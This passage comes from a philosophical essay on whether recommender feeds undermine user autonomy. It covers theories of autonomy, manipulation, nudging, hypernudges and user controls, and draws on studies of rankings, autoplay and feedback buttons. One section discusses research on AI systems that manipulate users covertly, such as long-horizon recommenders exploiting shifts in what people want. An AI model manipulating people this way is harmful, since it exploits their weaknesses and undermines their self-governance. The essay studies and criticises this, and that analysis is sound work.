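Suppose that Ruth and Dana both like cooking videos. Their feeds start showing them low-calorie recipes, then people who film everything they eat in a day, and then people who boast of eating almost nothing. After six months, both watch these videos every night and are dieting dangerously. Ruth hates it and wishes she could stop, while Dana is proud of her discipline and doesn't want to change. The example is invented but plausible, since Solheim and Wang report that algorithms suggested weight-loss content to users interested in body positivity.

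In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. People govern themselves when they want to be moved by the desires that move them. As Brown recounts, Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction as a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". Ruth's situation is similar, so she lacks autonomy in this part of her life.

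Dana has no such conflict. Frankfurt accepted that an addict who is glad of his addiction takes the drug of his own free will, and he would have to say much the same of her. This makes his theory hard to use for judging recommenders. If a feed changes a person's second-order desires along with her first-order ones, no conflict remains, so the most thorough influence passes the test most easily. Gary Watson raised a related objection in 1975. A second-order desire is only one more desire, and it isn't clear why it should have special authority to represent what the person really wants. Watson looked to a person's values instead, and Michael Bratman has looked to her long-term plans, but Dana would pass these tests too, because she values thinness and has planned her year around it.

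Conflicts like Ruth's, but milder, seem to be common. Brown cites another result from the digital addiction experiment, in which 78 per cent of the people who could set binding limits on their own use did so and kept using the limits into the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. These people did act on their second-order desires once they had a tool for it.

John Christman's account of autonomy, first published in 1991, handles cases like Dana's by looking at how the desire arose. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she been paying attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on this without something distorting her judgement. Suppose Dana saw a log of the past six months, showing that the feed recommended each step because similar users had watched a little longer, and that nobody ever considered whether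 the diet was safe. If she were appalled and said she would have stopped it, her desire to diet would not be autonomous, however content she had been the day before. A man who came to love jazz through the same mechanism would probably not object to what his log showed, in which case his love of jazz could still be autonomous.

This matches a common reaction to the two cases, but the result depends heavily on who is answering. If Dana reads the log after six months of dieting videos, she may defend every step, as Bob the converted conspiracy theorist would defend his conversion. Christman could reply that her judgement is distorted, especially since severe undereating can narrow a person's thinking. But then we would need to know what undistorted judgement looks like before we could use the test to decide any case.

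Klenk and Hancock (2019) also point out, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, that questions about the origin of a preference can go on without end. If Dana endorses her diet, we can ask where that endorsement came from, then where its grounds came from, and so on. A theory that required an acceptable origin at every step would imply that nobody is autonomous.

Other philosophers make autonomy depend on reasons that people other than the agent can assess. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person must be able to recognise and respond to a suitable range of reasons for and against what she does. Suppose Dana's doctor tells her that she is losing bone. Dana passes this test if the news could lead her to eat more, but if no fact about her health would change her diet, she fails, even though she endorses the diet and approves of its history. The test avoids guesses about what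 she would say under ideal conditions. But somebody has to decide which reasons count, and the test might also fail a monk who disregards his doctor during a strict fast.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) adds conditions on a person's circumstances. To be autonomous, she needs an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation, as well as the necessary mental abilities. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to keep him alive. He can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear, but these choices are too trivial to make his life autonomous.

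Dana has more options than Raz's man in the pit. Her feed shows her little except dieting, but she can open a cookbook, have dinner with a friend or use another app. A fourteen-year-old whose friends and ideas about food come almost entirely from one app might not have adequate options. On Raz's view, therefore, the same feed can leave one user with adequate options and another without them. Whether Dana had independence depends on whether the feed manipulated her.

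Relational accounts start from the fact that people become autonomous, or fail to, among other people. A person learns to trust her own judgement partly because others take it seriously, and she needs people around her who will question it. A feed could weaken Dana's autonomy by filling her evenings with strangers who praise her for not eating, while she sees less of the sister who would have objected. Natalie Stoljar goes further and argues that preferences based on oppressive norms aren't autonomous even if the person endorses them. Dana's pride may rest on one such norm, the idea that a woman's worth depends on being thin.

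This may be the most natural explanation of what is wrong in Dana's case, but it gives the recommender a smaller role. Magazines were spreading the same norm long before feeds existed, so a company is responsible only for what its ranking added. Stoljar's version also implies that one of Dana's deepest commitments isn't really hers, and we should hesitate to accept that from a theory meant to protect people's authority over their own lives.

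### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion instead offers her reasons she can weigh, and coercion openly leaves her only one reasonable option. Deception is a kind of manipulation that plants a false belief, but someone can also manipulate her without telling her anything false, by playing on her mood or exploiting a bias such as anchoring.

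One paper gives the example of a psychiatrist who advertises. A banner with contact details on a health website is fine, but it would be manipulative to show it only to people whom a system flags as possibly depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. Such targeting is close to feasible. In 2017 an Australian newspaper published details from an internal Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements at them.

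On this account, manipulation threatens a person's ability to think a choice through and act on her own conclusion, as well as her ability to act for reasons she would endorse. Susser and colleagues therefore think manipulation harms people even when it also benefits them. If a bad habit you had fought all your life vanished overnight, you would be glad, but also uneasy at not knowing why. Susser and colleagues accept that a great enough benefit, such as saving a life, can justify the harm.

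Now suppose that Dana lingers on dieting videos mostly late at night, after seeing photographs of friends at the beach, and that the system has learned to show her the videos then. This exploits a weakness. The influence is also covert, because although Dana knows that the app personalises her feed, she doesn't know about this pattern and has no way to discover it. But nobody at the company chose to do this to her, and the ranking model is a large mathematical function, so it is not obvious that anyone or anything acted intentionally.

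In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine whether a system can manipulate people without its designers intending it to. They characterise manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive to manipulate is not enough, because a system may never learn to act on it. They say a system has intent when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness or moral status.

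One way to look for such intent is to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans do in their test for user tampering. If dieting videos did not make Dana want more of them, a long-horizon recommender that had been relying on that effect would show her fewer, while a myopic one would show her just as many. By this test, only the long-horizon recommender had intent.

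Dana may be unable to tell the two systems apart, so this kind of intent is a poor guide to what happened to her. It is more useful for predicting what a system will do, because a system that reliably pursues an effect may find another way to produce it when engineers block the first. Carroll and colleagues find problems with defining manipulation either with or without intent. If the definition leaves intent out, a single bad recommendation from a system trying things at random could count as manipulation. Including intent requires a way to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on one.

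The intention could instead belong to the people who run the system. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without being aware that they intend to, if they aim at some result and are reckless about how they get it. This account fits recommenders fairly well. Developers who want users hooked are aiming at a result, and a company that learns its recommendations can lead users from recipes to starvation, but leaves the ranking unchanged, is at least reckless. Carroll and colleagues also insist that a system's unpredictable behaviour doesn't excuse its designers.

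Klenk and Hancock dispute that manipulation always undermines autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps people free themselves from social expectations by reminding them of their goals and prompting them to reconsider their motives. A user named Cordula drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and fully endorses her new life. Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her, even though she meets the usual conditions for autonomy.

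Cordula chose the app for this purpose and its reminders are in plain view, so it hasn't manipulated her by Susser and colleagues' definition, and the example doesn't refute them. But Klenk and Hancock are right that the connection between manipulation and loss of autonomy needs evidence. A company may try to exploit a weakness and fail, or succeed for one evening without affecting how the person runs her life.

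Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish between having the capacities of an autonomous person and having a right to be treated as one. Clickbait can violate that right even when it fails. An experienced reader who scrolls past it keeps her capacities intact, but whoever designed it still treated her as someone to exploit. A feed may also damage someone's capacities by accident, without anyone having designed it to exploit her. Ruth and Dana could be in that position, and the damage would matter just as much.

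### What people learn about themselves from a feed

Influence on identity can also be welcome. Brown writes about authenticity, or being true to oneself, which in this account requires both self-understanding and harmony between first- and second-order desires. For example, suppose a lawyer chose her career to please her parents but would rather paint. She has to recognise this deeper desire before she can follow it, and other people's remarks may help her recognise it.

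On the harmony of desires, Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires "by design", because they rely on clicks and viewing time, which are poor evidence of what people want to want. This is slightly overstated. Clicks and viewing time do leave out second-order desires, but the two levels of desire often agree. Someone who enjoys sourdough videos and is content to enjoy them gets what she wants on both levels. The frustration also seems to depend on the kind of content, since in the Twitter audit it was the political posts selected by the ranking that people wanted less.

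Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and that Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". She then realised that she was bisexual. The philosopher Casey Doyle has warned that people who let an algorithm tell them what they feel give up responsibility for making up their own minds. Brown replies that House did make up her own mind, because the recommendations raised a question that she answered herself.

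People can also draw the wrong conclusion from their recommendations. In one of Brown's examples, Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, notices that her feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim, and cuts down contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have picked the content because of the part of London she lives in. Brown concludes that recommenders will reliably help people understand themselves only if they explain their recommendations, and that "users like you enjoyed this" is worthless unless it specifies how the users are alike.

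An accurate explanation might still mislead Dana. The system could truthfully tell her that it shows her dieting videos because she watches so many, and she might infer that she has always cared about thinness. But six months of recommendations helped cause that viewing. A feed is better evidence of a person's desires when she can check it against something it hasn't shaped, as House could check hers against past feelings.

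### Word of mouth and outside causes

Sceptics doubt that any of this is new, and Bonicalzi and colleagues set out their case without fully sharing it. Collaborative filtering resembles word of mouth because it passes on what people with similar tastes enjoyed, and nobody thinks a friend's restaurant tip violates anyone's autonomy. Without filtering, people would face more options than they could examine and might choose worse by their own standards. A good recommender could even strengthen autonomy by showing reliable sources to people who have no time to look for them. Bonicalzi and colleagues hold that people can be autonomous without doing all their own research. Knowing when to defer to an expert is part of responding well to reasons. If Dana's feed had ranked dietitians above influencers, she might have been better able to govern her own life.

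Milano and colleagues answer that word of mouth works through trust and shared experience, whereas users of a recommender don't know whose behaviour lies behind a suggestion and can't see the model that produced it. A friend who recommends a diet can also say why, usually earns nothing from the hours one spends on it, and may notice when it has gone too far. But some friends are vain or have something to sell, and a recommender could be open about its reasons and do without advertising. The comparison therefore suggests judging recommenders case by case, with each acceptable to the extent that it shares the features that make a friend's advice acceptable.

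A bolder version of the sceptical argument is that every preference has outside causes. Dana learned to like cooking from her mother, learned what a kitchen should look like from television, and learned what to think of both from her friends. If a desire stops being autonomous whenever something outside the person caused it, nobody has autonomous desires. If outside causes are compatible with autonomy, the sceptic sees no reason to treat the feed's influence as a special case.

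This argument would equally excuse indoctrination. None of the theories requires that a desire have no outside cause. Depending on the theory, the person must endorse the desire, must not have been disposed to resist its development, must be able to respond to reasons, or must have adequate options and supportive relationships. A love of cooking that Dana learned from her mother can meet all of these conditions, while her urge to starve may fail most of them. Susser and colleagues similarly argue that people don't feel constantly manipulated by everyday influences because they can usually notice them and take them into account when deciding.

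By the same reasoning, critics cannot conclude that a recommender violated someone's autonomy just because it changed what she wanted, even if a perfect experiment proved the change.

### Which charges survive

The charges that Milano and colleagues collected fare differently on the four accounts that have the most to say about Ruth and Dana:

| Charge | Frankfurt | Christman | Raz | Relational accounts |
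|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tastes in one direction | Holds if she disowns the new desire | Holds if she would have resisted the steering | Holds if the steering is manipulative | Holds if it feeds on a demeaning norm |
| "Addicting" her to content | Holds if she wants to stop and can't | Holds if she would have resisted the habit | Holds if it exploits a weakness covertly | Holds if it isolates her |
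| Limiting her options | Rarely holds | Holds if it kept her from reflecting | Holds if too little remains elsewhere | Holds if it cuts her off from people she needs |
| Sorting her into hidden categories | Fails by itself | Holds if she would have resisted a desire that grew out of it | Fails by itself | Holds if it undermines her trust in her own judgement |

Of the charges against recommender systems, addiction is the best supported when the user wants to stop. On Frankfurt's account, such an addiction directly violates her autonomy, and someone in Ruth's position would usually also have resisted the habit had she seen it forming. The charge about hidden categories is the weakest because it depends on the category having some effect on the person, which the philosophical papers describe but don't measure.

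Limiting options matters most on Raz's account, where whether it violates autonomy depends less on the feed than on the person's other options. A feed full of dieting videos leaves most adults with plenty of other things to watch and do. If the only job site in a region narrowed its listings in the same way, it could close off careers.

The charge that steering violates autonomy is the hardest to judge, because so much depends on the individual user. The same ranking change may give one user an interest she is grateful for and another a desire she would have resisted.

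These verdicts also cast doubt on where Milano and colleagues put autonomy in their table. Their category, an immediate violation of rights, fits covert manipulation, because the attempt is disrespectful whether or not it works. But habits, narrowed options and changed identities develop over months, and in many users they never develop. Each dieting video only slightly raised the chance that Dana would lose some of her autonomy, so much of the charge of violating autonomy belongs in the column for exposure to risk. A company could then be wronging every user it exposes to a serious risk of this kind, including the many who watch a few dieting videos and lose interest.

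## Is every recommendation a nudge, and when does it restrict choice?

Milano and colleagues count nudging among the threats to autonomy, but later in the paper they write, "Any recommendation is a nudging, and any nudging embeds values." If every recommendation is a nudge, nudging can't be what separates a threatening recommender from a harmless one.

The term comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their standard example is a cafeteria whose manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake so that more people take fruit. They define a nudge as something that changes behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives, and that is easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level qualifies, but banning junk food doesn't because it removes an option.

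Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudges as part of libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards what is better for them, by their own judgement, and leaves them free to refuse. Writers disagree about whether a nudge has to be for the person's benefit. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, read the original account as saying that nudging always benefits the person. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, separates nudging from paternalism, since people often say that supermarkets nudge their customers, even though supermarkets are not paternalists. On the stricter reading, not every recommendation is a nudge, because a hotel list sorted by commission doesn't aim at the traveller's good. The claim that every recommendation is a nudge is more plausible on Hansen's reading, which doesn't require that aim.

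### Nudges that come with any list

Jesse and Jannach's survey supports the claim. They collected 87 nudging mechanisms from the research literature and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Mechanisms | Example in a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Decision information: what people learn about the options | 45 | Highlighting an item's price |
| Decision structure: how the options are arranged | 23 | Ranking, or a default such as autoplay |
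| Decision assistance: help in carrying out one's own plans | 8 | A reminder of a goal the user has set |
| Social decision appeal: what other people do or feel | 11 | "Customers also bought" |

"Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems" lists 87 nudging mechanisms and classifies 14 of them as inherent in any system that filters and ranks, including ordering, hiding, simplifying and following the herd. None of the 14 belongs to the category of decision assistance, which covers mechanisms that help people keep to their own plans. A recommender therefore nudges people by arranging and describing options, whether or not anyone intends it to, but it helps them keep to their plans only if a designer adds that function.

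The survey found 11 user studies that measured whether nudges in recommenders changed behaviour. Eight found an effect, usually an immediate one, and no study checked whether people felt manipulated.

A mechanism on the list doesn't necessarily meet Thaler and Sunstein's conditions for a nudge. For example, the list includes hiding, and hiding an option well enough can have the same effect as forbidding it.

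### Position and labels

The first condition is a predictable effect on behaviour. An item's position in a list seems to have one, but the effect is hard to measure because a good ranking puts the items people want at the top, and they would have picked many of those anyway. In one dataset from the booking site Expedia, about a third of searches showed hotels in random order, which helps separate the effect of position from people's preferences. *The Power of Rankings* (2018) uses about 4.5 million records from this experiment, left after Ursu removed errors such as implausible prices.

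Hotels near the top got more clicks and bookings even when the order was random. On average, moving a hotel down one place discouraged clicks as much as an extra cost of $1.92 would have. If every place counted equally, moving from first to tenth would have the same effect as an extra cost of about $17. But once a visitor had clicked on a hotel, its position no longer affected whether she booked it, which suggests that the order didn't change how people judged the hotels they looked at.

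The effect of position also depends on the item and the layout. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* combines data from about a million visits to the booking site Travelocity with randomised experiments, and finds that a low position hurt higher-class hotels more. Jesse and Jannach describe a 2014 study of web searches in which showing results in a grid instead of a list greatly reduced the effect of order.

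A "recommended" label works less directly. In experiments by Sören Köcher and colleagues, also described in the survey, people chose larger backpacks on average when the label was on an especially large one, although the label did not make them choose the labelled product more often. The shift towards larger backpacks is still predictable, but a shop that counted only sales of the labelled backpack would miss it.

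Platforms can measure very small effects of this kind. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that about two months of improvements to Netflix's algorithm raised the number of days on which people played something by 0.21 per cent. Like the cafeteria manager, Netflix can predict a tendency across many people, but it can't tell from this result whether a particular subscriber will watch anything tonight.

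### Does a ranking change incentives?

Thaler and Sunstein's condition covers only economic incentives, and scrolling past a hotel costs no money. Hansen thinks this is too narrow because, taken literally, it would let a 10,000-volt electric shock count as a nudge. Hansen follows the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch in also including time, trouble and social sanctions.

If incentives include time and trouble, a ranked list changes them, since the thirtieth hotel takes more effort to reach than the first. Hansen's revised definition is based on another remark in *Nudge*, that a nudge affects human beings but would not affect a perfectly rational agent. Such an agent, if her time were limited, would also start at the top of the list and stop when looking further was no longer worth it. She would also treat a high position as information if she had reason to think the site put suitable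 hotels first, and Hansen does not count plain information as a nudge.

The Expedia result fits this picture of a sensible person saving effort. Much of what a ranked list does is therefore not nudging by Hansen's definition. The made-up ratings in the sitcom experiment are a clearer case of nudging, since they swayed even people who had already watched the episode.

### Switching off autoplay

Autoplay is an even better example. When a Netflix episode ends, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 regular viewers in the United States, none of whom had turned autoplay off before. The researchers had a randomly chosen half turn it off for 10 to 17 days, and compared everyone's viewing records with those from the previous six months.

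Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because taking part in the study made people think of Netflix. It rose by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay, a large difference for people who had been watching about 50 minutes a day. Sessions in that group were also 17.6 minutes shorter, relative to the control group, and the pauses between episodes grew by 24 seconds. Pauses that short can't account for the 21 minutes, so people must have stopped watching sooner.

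The 21-minute figure is somewhat uncertain. Viewing records don't show whether anybody is watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and autoplay keeps going after they do, so some of those minutes may come from episodes nobody saw. The researchers also compared the change with 164 earlier periods, but these overlap so much that they amount to only about sixteen separate ones.

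A perfectly rational viewer would not show an effect anywhere near this size, because pressing a button to start the next episode takes too little effort to stop her from watching an episode she wants.

Autoplay may not be easy to avoid. Anyone can stop a single episode, but viewers could turn autoplay off permanently only in the browser version of Netflix, and 92 per cent of the participants watched on a smart television. Although all the participants had autoplay on before the experiment, 62 per cent disagreed that they liked episodes to play automatically. However, 95 per cent felt in control of how long they watched.

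### How much of the claim survives

| Condition | Ranked list | Autoplay | Default feed | "Recommended" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable effect | Yes, on what people look at | Yes, longer sessions | Yes, on what people see and how long they stay | Yes, on the kind of item they choose |
| Forbids nothing | Only for items that are on the list | Yes | Only if the app has another feed | Yes |
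| Incentives little changed | Money yes, effort no | Yes | Yes, if switching is quick | Yes |
| Easy to avoid | Near the top | For one episode, but less so for good | Only if the app remembers the user's choice | Yes |
| In the chooser's own interest | Depends on the value model | Differs between viewers | Differs between users | Depends on why the item has the label |

The first half of Milano and colleagues' sentence is therefore too strong. Some recommendations change nothing, such as a film the subscriber was about to look up anyway. Others go beyond nudging because the alternatives are too hard to reach. A great many recommendations fall between these two cases and do meet the original definition of a nudge.

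Systems differ most in the last row of the table. A ranking can serve both the user and the company. The Travelocity study found that ranking hotels by their estimated value to customers could significantly increase the search engine's revenue. But a ranking doesn't have to serve both, and a list sorted by commission looks the same to the user.

The second half of the sentence, that any nudging embeds values, is easier to defend. Jesse and Jannach note that no way of presenting options is entirely neutral, because every screen puts them in some order. Showing the newest posts first, for example, favours people who post often. Since no designer can avoid this, it isn't an objection to any particular recommender. Users can reasonably object when they don't know which aims the order serves, a complaint Milano and colleagues also make.

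### Hypernudges

The fruit in the cafeteria is in the same place for everybody, and it stays there. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for influence that is personal and keeps changing. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2017) contrasts a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps gives each driver her own directions, and if she ignores one, it works out a new route from where she is.

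Yeung describes three ways such a system continually uses data. It adjusts what a person sees in response to her behaviour and surroundings. It sends data about her to the company, which can use them for other purposes. It also adjusts to trends across the whole population. A single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects only the one or two vehicles crossing it.

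Suppose a woman notices that her video app always opens with a cliffhanger, and she starts skipping the first clip. The app records each skip and tries a different opening, so avoiding one nudge helps the system choose the next. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at the front of the counter, by contrast, might never notice a customer who reached past it.

Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, argues that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, rather than a special type of nudge. Personalisation alone does not make something a hypernudge. In one American programme, students applying for financial aid received text messages telling them to start, finish or check their applications, depending on their progress. A short computer script could do this, and the messages changed only at set intervals. A system like Google Maps, by contrast,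 reacts within seconds and draws on many more kinds of data.

On this account, a single recommendation can be a nudge, while the feed that produces it is a hypernudge. The distinction matters because a nudge must be easy to avoid, and someone can easily skip any one of 200 videos but still find it hard to avoid spending the evening watching them. Mills identifies three burdens that hypernudges may place on people: avoiding the influence, understanding it, and being experimented on. Knowledge of how a feed works goes out of date, unlike knowledge of how a cafeteria is arranged, which someone can still use the next day.

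Yeung calls these techniques "extraordinarily powerful", which goes further than the evidence. In the Netflix simulation, switching to a list of the most popular titles reduced engagement by only 12 per cent, so most viewing would apparently continue without personalisation. Directions that update can also be better for people than fixed ones, for example when there is an accident ahead. The danger depends on who chooses the goal. Drivers enter their own destination in Google Maps, but few feeds prompt users to say what they want.

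### Removing, burying and making costly to find

A nudge is supposed to leave every option open, but candidate generation may cut millions of items to about 500 before ranking begins, and a person may look at only 50 of those. Yeung similarly notes that a person using a search engine is free in theory to go through hundreds of thousands of results but in practice looks at the first page or two. Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani add in *Recommender Systems and Autonomy* that the way options are arranged can make them harder to identify and consider, even if none is removed.

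A platform can keep a hotel from a traveller in several ways, and they leave her in different positions:

| What the site does | What she can still do |
|---|---|
| Removes the hotel from the site altogether | Nothing on that site |
| Buries it in 400th place | Reach it by scrolling, if she has the patience |
| Leaves it out of her list but keeps its page | Find it by name, if she already knows that it exists |

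An item that fails candidate generation is usually like the hotel in the last row. Users can't reach it by scrolling through that batch of 500, but they may find it by searching for its exact title. The company hasn't removed the hotel, but the effect is almost the same for a traveller who has never heard of it.

Hansen reports that, by Thaler and Sunstein's standard, burying an option is not a nudge, as when a supermarket puts sweets in an obscure part of the store. But Hansen finds no sharp line between sweets at eye level and sweets behind the counter. The Expedia estimate shows why a line is hard to draw. A cost of $1.92 is easy to ignore, but each further place down the list adds to it, and there is no particular place at which a nudge becomes a restriction.

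Removing an option isn't always a restriction either. Hansen imagines a shop with three laptops:

| | Price | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 300 GB |
| B | $300 | 200 GB |
| C | $450 | 250 GB |

Nobody has a reason to buy C, because A is cheaper and has more storage. But C makes A look good by comparison, so more people choose A when C is on display. A shop that removes C changes what people buy without taking away anything they had reason to want. Hansen counts removing C as a nudge, but would not count removing A or B as one. By this standard, filtering out hotels in the wrong city is harmless, but filtering out a suitable hotel because it pays a low commission restricts choice.

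On a large platform, even a perfect filter would leave out things people want. Suppose a user would enjoy 2,000 of the videos on a site, but the system has room to recommend only 500. Even if she would enjoy every video it recommends, it leaves out 1,500 others she would also enjoy. She has time for only 50, so she couldn't have watched most of those 1,500 anyway, but the filter has made most of the decision about which 50 she watches.

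### Is too much choice a problem?

Someone has to select which posts people see, because there are too many to read. Djeffal and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that people posted 5,787 tweets every second, or about 500 million a day. Reading one day's tweets at one per second would take nearly sixteen years.

People also often give a psychological reason for filtering, which is choice overload, the idea that having more options makes people less likely to choose anything, or less happy with what they choose. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a Californian supermarket, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. 60 per cent of passing shoppers stopped at the large display and 40 per cent at the small one, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with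 30 per cent at the small one.

Later research did not confirm this as a general rule. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues closely repeated the jam experiment and a similar one with chocolates, and found no overload in either. In 2010 they combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied widely, with more choice putting people off in some experiments and helping them in others. In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues argued that the average hid a pattern. In their analysis, overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult or people were unsure what they liked.

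Dirk Bollen and colleagues found in a 2010 experiment that people considered a list of 20 good film recommendations more attractive than a list of 5, but harder to choose from. People were about equally satisfied with their choice from either list, which suggests that the two effects can cancel out.

Choice overload is therefore a weak reason for showing somebody 5 films instead of 20. The experiments compare sets that a person can look through in a few minutes, but nobody has time to look through 500 million tweets, so larger cuts can be justified without choice overload. Limited time is a reason to filter, but not a reason to use a particular filter or to filter more than time requires.

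### What the user cannot see

Jesse and Jannach acknowledge that filtering out options for particular users can breach the freedom of choice that some definitions of digital nudging require. A traveller can reject the first hotel on a list, but if the site has left out a hotel she would have loved, she has no way of knowing, and a survey about her stay won't reveal the omission.

The company may not know about the omission either, because it collects no reactions to items it doesn't show. According to Luo and colleagues, the Chinese video platform only found out that some users wanted more celebrity videos because its bedtime reminders happened to feature celebrities.

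By Raz's standard of adequate options, missing a celebrity video is trivial, but missing the only affordable flat near one's work is not.

### Who leaves the default feed?

A second feed lets users compare it with the first, and European law now requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Whether this restores choice depends partly on whether people use it.

Few users switch to a chronological feed if they have to look for it. After Twitter made a ranked timeline the default in 2016, it said that a low single-digit percentage of users had opted out. By the summer of 2023, the chronological feed had its own tab next to the ranked one, and 24 per cent of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second comes from Americans in a paid study. Still, the gap is what we would expect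 if making the alternative visible encourages people to use it.

The 76 per cent who used the ranked feed may have preferred it, or they may never have thought about it. The autoplay experiment helps here because it made people try the alternative. None of the participants had ever turned autoplay off before. After less than three weeks without it, about half planned to turn it back on, a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided.

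So for roughly a third of these people, leaving the default alone had been poor evidence that they liked it. But inertia may have worked in the other direction too, since leaving autoplay off now required no action. One participant who wanted it back gave only the reason "I like putting things back like they were". The findings also rest on the stated plans of only 38 people, and the researchers didn't check what they went on to do.

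A platform could learn much more by randomly assigning half of its new users to start on each feed, with both tabs clearly visible. If most people in both groups were using the ranked feed a few months later, its popularity would reflect a preference. If most people in each group had stayed on the feed they started with, the 76 per cent figure would be weak evidence of what people want.

Whether a ranked feed is easy to avoid also depends on how users switch away from it. When Instagram brought back a chronological feed in 2022, users couldn't make it their default and had to select it again each time. The ranked feed therefore wasn't easy to avoid, even though each selection took only a moment.

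Even a switch that works well only lets the user choose between two feeds that both leave things out. A chronological feed typically contains only posts from accounts she follows, so it won't show her the hotel, video or news story that the ranked feed left out unless one of those accounts posts it. The ranked feed can also still affect what she sees after she switches, because she may still follow accounts it led her to, as people did on X.

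## Can a recommender leave preferences in the user's hands?

Choosing between a ranked feed and a chronological one lets a user reject a ranking, but it doesn't let her say what she wants instead. Designers have tried to give users more say, or to make the feed serve them better without asking them to do anything. These remedies change different parts of the system, and the evidence for them differs a lot:

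| Remedy | What it changes | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons and topic settings | The signals one user sends | Real users and simulated accounts |
| A written profile the user can edit | The system's description of that user | Simulated edits to past data |
| Ranking by survey answers | The value model for everybody | Real users, mostly in companies' own tests |
| Bridging-based ranking | The value model for everybody | Real users |
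| Third-party rankers | Who does the ranking | Real users, who did not choose their ranker |
| AI agents that filter for a person | Who receives the recommendations | None of whether they protect preferences |

Penalties for preference shifts, like the one Carroll and colleagues proposed, have also worked only in simulation.

### Rejecting recommendations

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's feedback buttons. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reports that 22,722 volunteers contributed data. A browser extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video, and Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback in each of four groups and sent nothing in the fifth. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

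No button prevented even half of these unwanted recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. YouTube replied, in a statement that 9to5Google quoted, that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics, because this could create echo chambers. The reply has some merit, since someone who rejects one horror clip may not want to lose all horror, and Mozilla would have counted a similar clip as a failure.

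Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a very different result for "Not interested" in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their simulated accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the American political right, and then used one control repeatedly. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average.

The simulated accounts rejected a matching video whenever they found one on the homepage, and watched nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as they liked, so their viewing may have contradicted their feedback. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside the video being played, where feedback had less effect in both studies. The button therefore seems to work on the homepage for a very persistent user. But 44 per cent of the 300 American adults surveyed in the second study did not know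 it existed.

In a later audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a user's behaviour changes again. They trained simulated TikTok accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history into several new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. In a first test, accounts that kept watching cooking videos were shown them 30.5 per cent of the time. Skipping them reduced this to 16 per cent, and tapping "Not interested" reduced it to 4.75 per cent, about the level for an account with no history.

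In the main experiment, some accounts rejected their topic for 200 videos and then began watching it again. The researchers counted this as a relapse if the account then got significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 for those that had tapped "Not interested".

If a recommender lets recent viewing override an earlier instruction to hide a topic, someone who has taken up cooking again would welcome it, but someone trying to stop betting might not, because watching a betting video late at night doesn't mean that she no longer wants to stop. Trattner (2026) argues in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that if a user pauses or removes a topic, the instruction should hold for its stated period unless she deliberately changes it. A softer request to "show less" could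 still give way to later behaviour. This seems right, since a user who wants the system to keep learning can choose the softer request.

### Asking in plain language

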